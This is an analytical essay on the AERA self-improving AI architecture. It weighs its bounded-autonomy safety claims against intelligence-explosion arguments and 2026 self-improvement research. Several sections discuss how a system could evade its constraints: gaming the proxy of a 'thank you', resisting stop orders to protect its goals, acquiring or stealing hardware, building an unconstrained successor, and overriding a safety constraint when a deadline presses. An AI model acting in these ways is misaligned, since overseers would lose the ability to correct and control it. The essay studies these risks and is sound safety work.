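The claim that AERA stays within limits rests on its design, as does the claim that it improves itself recursively. Nivel and colleagues rely on the three limits of bounded autonomy: the system's mission, the parts it may not rewrite, and its finite resources and knowledge. The protected parts include the management of motivations, because rewriting that might let the system escape its designers' constraints.

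Of these limits, only the protected parts are a barrier that designers build. A mission limits a system only as long as the system's motivations make it follow the mission, and scarcity depends on the particular machine and may change.

The design requirements also restrict AERA to missions that do not demand strict determinism, since a system that keeps learning may handle the same situation differently the second time. Its designers expected it to reach its goals more and more reliably but could not list in advance the ways it would do so.

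### Experience instead of proof

A Gödel machine would have a solver, which works on tasks, and a searcher, which looks for improvements to the program. Before making a change, the searcher would have to prove mathematically that the change serves the machine's original utility function (its formal measure of success), that making it now is better than searching further, and that later rewrites will remain beneficial. Nivel and colleagues considered such a proof extremely hard to produce and pointed out that nobody had built such a machine.

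Steunebrink, a co-author of the 2013 report, later also identified a logical obstacle. In a project summary reproduced in Kumar's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (2016), he writes that Löb's theorem causes proof-based systems to lose trust in their future selves. The theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove, as a general rule, that whatever it proves is true. A machine therefore cannot simply accept the proofs of a successor that reasons by the same rules.

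AERA rewrites itself by adding and removing very small models, and Nivel and colleagues argue that it therefore needs no protection against destructive rewriting. Adding a model is safe because it will very likely start with a lower reliability than established models, so it has little influence until evidence accumulates. Removing a model is safe because it has already failed and the system immediately gets several candidates to replace it. In slides for an AI safety workshop in January 2017, Steunebrink described these changes as fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible.

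This is a good argument that AERA won't wreck its own skills, at least in an environment that gives it accurate feedback. Nivel and colleagues concede that its rewrites would be useless in a deceptive or hostile one. The argument is weaker as a case for safety, because the system discards a bad model only after the model has misled it, which does little harm in an interview but could do a lot in a power grid. Reliability measures whether predictions come true, not whether anyone wants the result. If a model correctly predicts that cutting power to a hospital will stabilise the grid, its reliability goes up. Only the drives can rule out such a plan, so the system's safety depends mostly on them.

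A Gödel machine's proofs would provide more assurance, since they would rule out any rewrite that worked against the original utility function. But they would protect a badly chosen function just as well as a good one.

### The case for an intelligence explosion

Nivel and colleagues did not discuss an intelligence explosion in their 2013 report, so the comparison with that literature is not theirs. In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion. He called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

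Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, starts from Good's argument and asks how large the returns are when a system reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He illustrates the question with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The level rose that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons were delayed. If each neutron had led to an average of 1.0006 immediate ones, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

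Self-improvement might fizzle out, grow steadily or explode, depending on how much further improvement each improvement yields. It would fizzle out if each equal gain in performance required exponentially more computing. Yudkowsky defends the explosive case by arguing that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken for the step before. An AI could also use its gains to speed up its processing and improve its basic algorithms, which people have never been able to do with their own brains.

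Nobody has measured these returns for AERA. Observation time rose steeply between the two interview experiments, which does not suggest explosive growth, but the tasks differed too much for the comparison to be conclusive.

### What the system improves

In another essay, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky distinguishes the things a process improves from the process itself. Natural selection has produced dinosaurs and cats, but with rare exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, its products have not changed how selection works. Scientists build on earlier science, but the human brain has stayed much the same. He calls the unchanged part a "protected interpreter", and he expects a sharp break with history once an AI can redesign every part of itself that does the optimising.

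AERA's executive has a protected interpreter with fixed procedures for scheduling, planning and learning. Under Yudkowsky's distinction, this puts AERA in the same group as natural selection and science. The fixed procedures are the best reason to expect AERA's self-improvement to stay bounded, but they are also a reason to doubt that it is recursive in the strong sense.

However, a fixed interpreter still leaves a system considerable room to improve. In Yudkowsky's own account, progress has accelerated while brains stayed the same, because discoveries make further discoveries easier. AERA's knowledge could grow in the same way. The executive also lets models adjust some of its settings, such as the reliability a model needs to run, and self-compilation would make the whole system faster.

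Protecting the executive also does not stop a system from writing a different program on another computer. S1 could not have done this, since it could only handle objects, point and speak. A more capable system with programming tools might build a successor with no protected parts, and designers would have to prevent that through the system's drives.

### Whether resources stay scarce

Nivel and colleagues describe scarcity as something the system constantly works to relieve. A shortage pushes it to become more efficient. This frees computing power for more speculative work, which uses the power up again. The limit holds at any given moment, but the system can do more and more within it. Yudkowsky goes further, suggesting that an AI could buy or steal access to far more hardware without waiting for new chip factories.

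In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that gains in efficiency tend to run out. An optimising compiler that processes its own source code might improve by 20% the first time and 3% the second, for a total of about 24%, and soon stop improving. He also argues that buying more memory is not recursive self-improvement, because it doesn't make the system better at improving itself. To qualify, the system would have to invent a faster kind of memory.

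The compiler example suggests that self-compilation would give AERA only a limited boost. The point about memory is less reassuring, because it concerns only which kinds of growth count as recursive. A system with a thousand times more hardware could do more damage either way. Computation also has physical limits, but Yampolskiy acknowledges that they are a long way off, so in practice finite resources bound a system only while someone controls its access to more.

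### Whether fixed drives hold

In 2009, Nivel and Thórisson envisioned a machine that would rebuild its motivations, goals and behaviours as its internal structure changed. In the same paper, they mention that in practice they had kept the drives "away from evolution". They presented this as the state of the work at that stage, and it became a rule of the design only in 2013.

A drive can still lose its influence without any change to its text. When an AERA system is short of computing power, it may lower the priority of some drives, which delays or cancels the goals that serve them. Nivel and colleagues wanted this flexibility so that the system could concentrate on its most important tasks, but they wanted it to apply to constraints as well as goals, which would include safety rules.

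The planning rules have a similar effect. If a plan would make another goal fail, the system drops the plan only if the other goal has a greater expected value, which depends partly on urgency. Suppose a delivery robot has 2 seconds left to hand over a parcel, and a constraint to keep clear of people for the next 9 seconds. If 9 seconds is the most distant deadline and the constant U is 1 second, the urgency is 0.8 for the delivery and 0.1 for the constraint. With likelihoods of 0.5 and 1, their expected values are 0.4 and 0.1, so the robot goes ahead with the delivery even though it predicts that it will violate the constraint. The published planning rules do not give constraints precedence, although a programmer could avoid this violation by reissuing the constraint with very short deadlines.

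Yudkowsky argues that goals should survive self-improvement even without a lock, because an agent judges changes to itself by its present goals and will normally reject a change that would replace them. Yampolskiy is more pessimistic about constraints, and thinks a system growing more rational is likely to treat them as biases and remove them. Both could be right if designers impose constraints from outside instead of making them part of the system's goals. AERA's constraints are part of its goals, which helps, but it still weighs them against its other goals.

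By 2017, Steunebrink had moved away from limits that designers fix at the start. His slides list the bounds as tasks, ethics, and limited resources and knowledge, so ethics takes the place that the protected architecture had in 2013. He adds that these bounds may be unknown beforehand and may change. Teachers would instil ethical values as the system grew, and those values would have to stabilise before the system could stop someone from pressing the off switch. This approach could correct a constraint that the designers got wrong, but it makes safety depend on the teaching and on finishing it in time.

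### Whether the drives capture what designers want

A drive can be stable and still fail to express what its designers want. AERA measures its success by visible signs, such as the interviewer's "thank you" for S1. But people also say "thank you" to be polite or to end a tiresome conversation. As a system gets better at predicting people, it may find more ways to get a "thank you" from people who aren't satisfied.

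Yudkowsky argues that human values are too complex for a simple instruction, such as making people happy, to capture. Locking AERA's motivations does not help. They consist of the drives and the models that link the drives to visible signs, so a lock that covers both would also preserve any mistake in the choice of sign.

Steunebrink's answer is to teach the system and put it through many "pressure tests" over time. He argues in his slides that a system can respect an ethical constraint only if it understands which chains of events would violate it. Kumar adds that researchers can observe and correct the system in its early stages, while the stakes are low. These measures should catch many bad proxies, but a system may pass every early test because it cannot yet find the loophole.

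S1 had little opportunity to exploit its own proxy because it learned from two cooperative people and did not experiment. Its designers hoped to add curiosity, which would make later systems better learners but also more likely to discover shortcuts that nobody had shown them.

### Whether operators can intervene

Nivel and colleagues wanted AERA to run for long periods without its designers. They write that an outside operator can give it only indirect instruction, which it must evaluate using its own knowledge, "like a human would". An order to stop is therefore one more input, which competes with the others for computing time and has an effect only if the system's models connect it to a goal.

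Operators can still cut the power, and a second AERA system could adjust the first one's thresholds from outside. These are real safeguards for a machine like S1, but they would be less dependable for a very capable system, because the reasoning that leads an agent to preserve its goals would also lead it to resist orders that conflict with them.

Nivel's later work gives priority to obedience. In the 2022 paper on Holon, the successor design, Steunebrink and colleagues equate general intelligence with "Work on Command", the ability to respond at any time to a change in the task or the environment. Their example is a machine ordered to stop assembling one product immediately and start on another, with partly different equipment and new kinds of defects and waste to avoid. Orders may add constraints as well as goals, and the system must respect safety constraints and be open to auditing. They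 describe their outlook as "AI as tool" rather than "AI as organism", whereas the 2009 definition of autonomy drew on biology.

Holon also brings back some of the formal checking that Nivel and Thórisson gave up in 2009. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine, to make sure that a combination of steps preserves a safety property, such as staying out of a forbidden area of a factory floor. This is a much smaller and more realistic task than proving that a rewrite will always be beneficial. The guarantee depends on how accurate the system's model of the factory is. The paper is a short summary and reports no tests.

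AERA's own bounds are equally untested. No one in either interview experiment gave S1 an order that conflicted with its goals, offered it an easier route to a "thank you", or let it acquire more computing power. The time limit in the second experiment came closest to a test. S1 kept to the limit when its partner talked for too long, but doing so also served its other goals, so the episode does not show what S1 would do if the limit and those goals conflicted.

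### Reception among safety researchers

Yampolskiy describes the 2013 work in his survey, but he defines bounded autonomy only as having parts that the system cannot modify, and omits the mission and resource limits. He also writes that no working recursively self-improving software was known to exist, although Nivel and colleagues had reported a prototype. The accounts differ because he reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that could replace their original algorithm with a completely different one several times, which AERA's fixed executive rules out. He leaves open whether goals and safety checks should stay unchanged in such a system.

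The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, funded the approach. According to Kumar, its grant programme recommended $196,650 for Steunebrink's project on "experience-based AI", which was to develop methods for guiding and testing the growth of systems like AERA. The grant shows that safety funders took the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea works.

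Steunebrink objected to a draft principle, discussed at the institute's 2017 conference, that an AI modifying its own algorithms must retain "verifiable safety of the full new system". In his slides he called this approach wrong and unsafe because it focused on the finished system instead of on how the system learns what would violate an ethical constraint.

### Self-improvement research in 2026

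Some recent writers use "bounded" to describe what a system improves rather than the limits its designers set. In Gradient Flow's 2026 newsletter *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction*, bounded self-improvement means that a system helps turn its experience into a tested, lasting change, while recursive self-improvement means that it improves the process that produces such changes. AERA's learning is bounded in this sense too, because its learning procedures are fixed.

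*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys work ranging from bounded self-refinement, such as systems revising their own outputs, to systems that conduct AI research. Another survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes the main goal of self-improving agents as "controllable evolution" from experience with little or no human input. He, Nivel and their co-authors had a similar goal in 2013.

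What a system improves matters a great deal for current agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 blog post, discusses an agent that changed its own working environment and so raised the score of the language model Kimi K3 from 69 to 79 out of 89 tasks. The post classes this as bounded because nobody had shown that the agent became better at finding its next change. The post also describes a benchmark that makes it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting a proxy. The agent edits the software around a model using one set of feedback, and a separate system then tests the result on hidden tasks.

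AI systems that conduct AI research come closer to improving the methods by which AI is improved. As long as people share the work, this fits what Yampolskiy calls indirect recursive improvement. But such research has no counterpart to AERA's fixed executive, because it is meant to change how models are built and trained.
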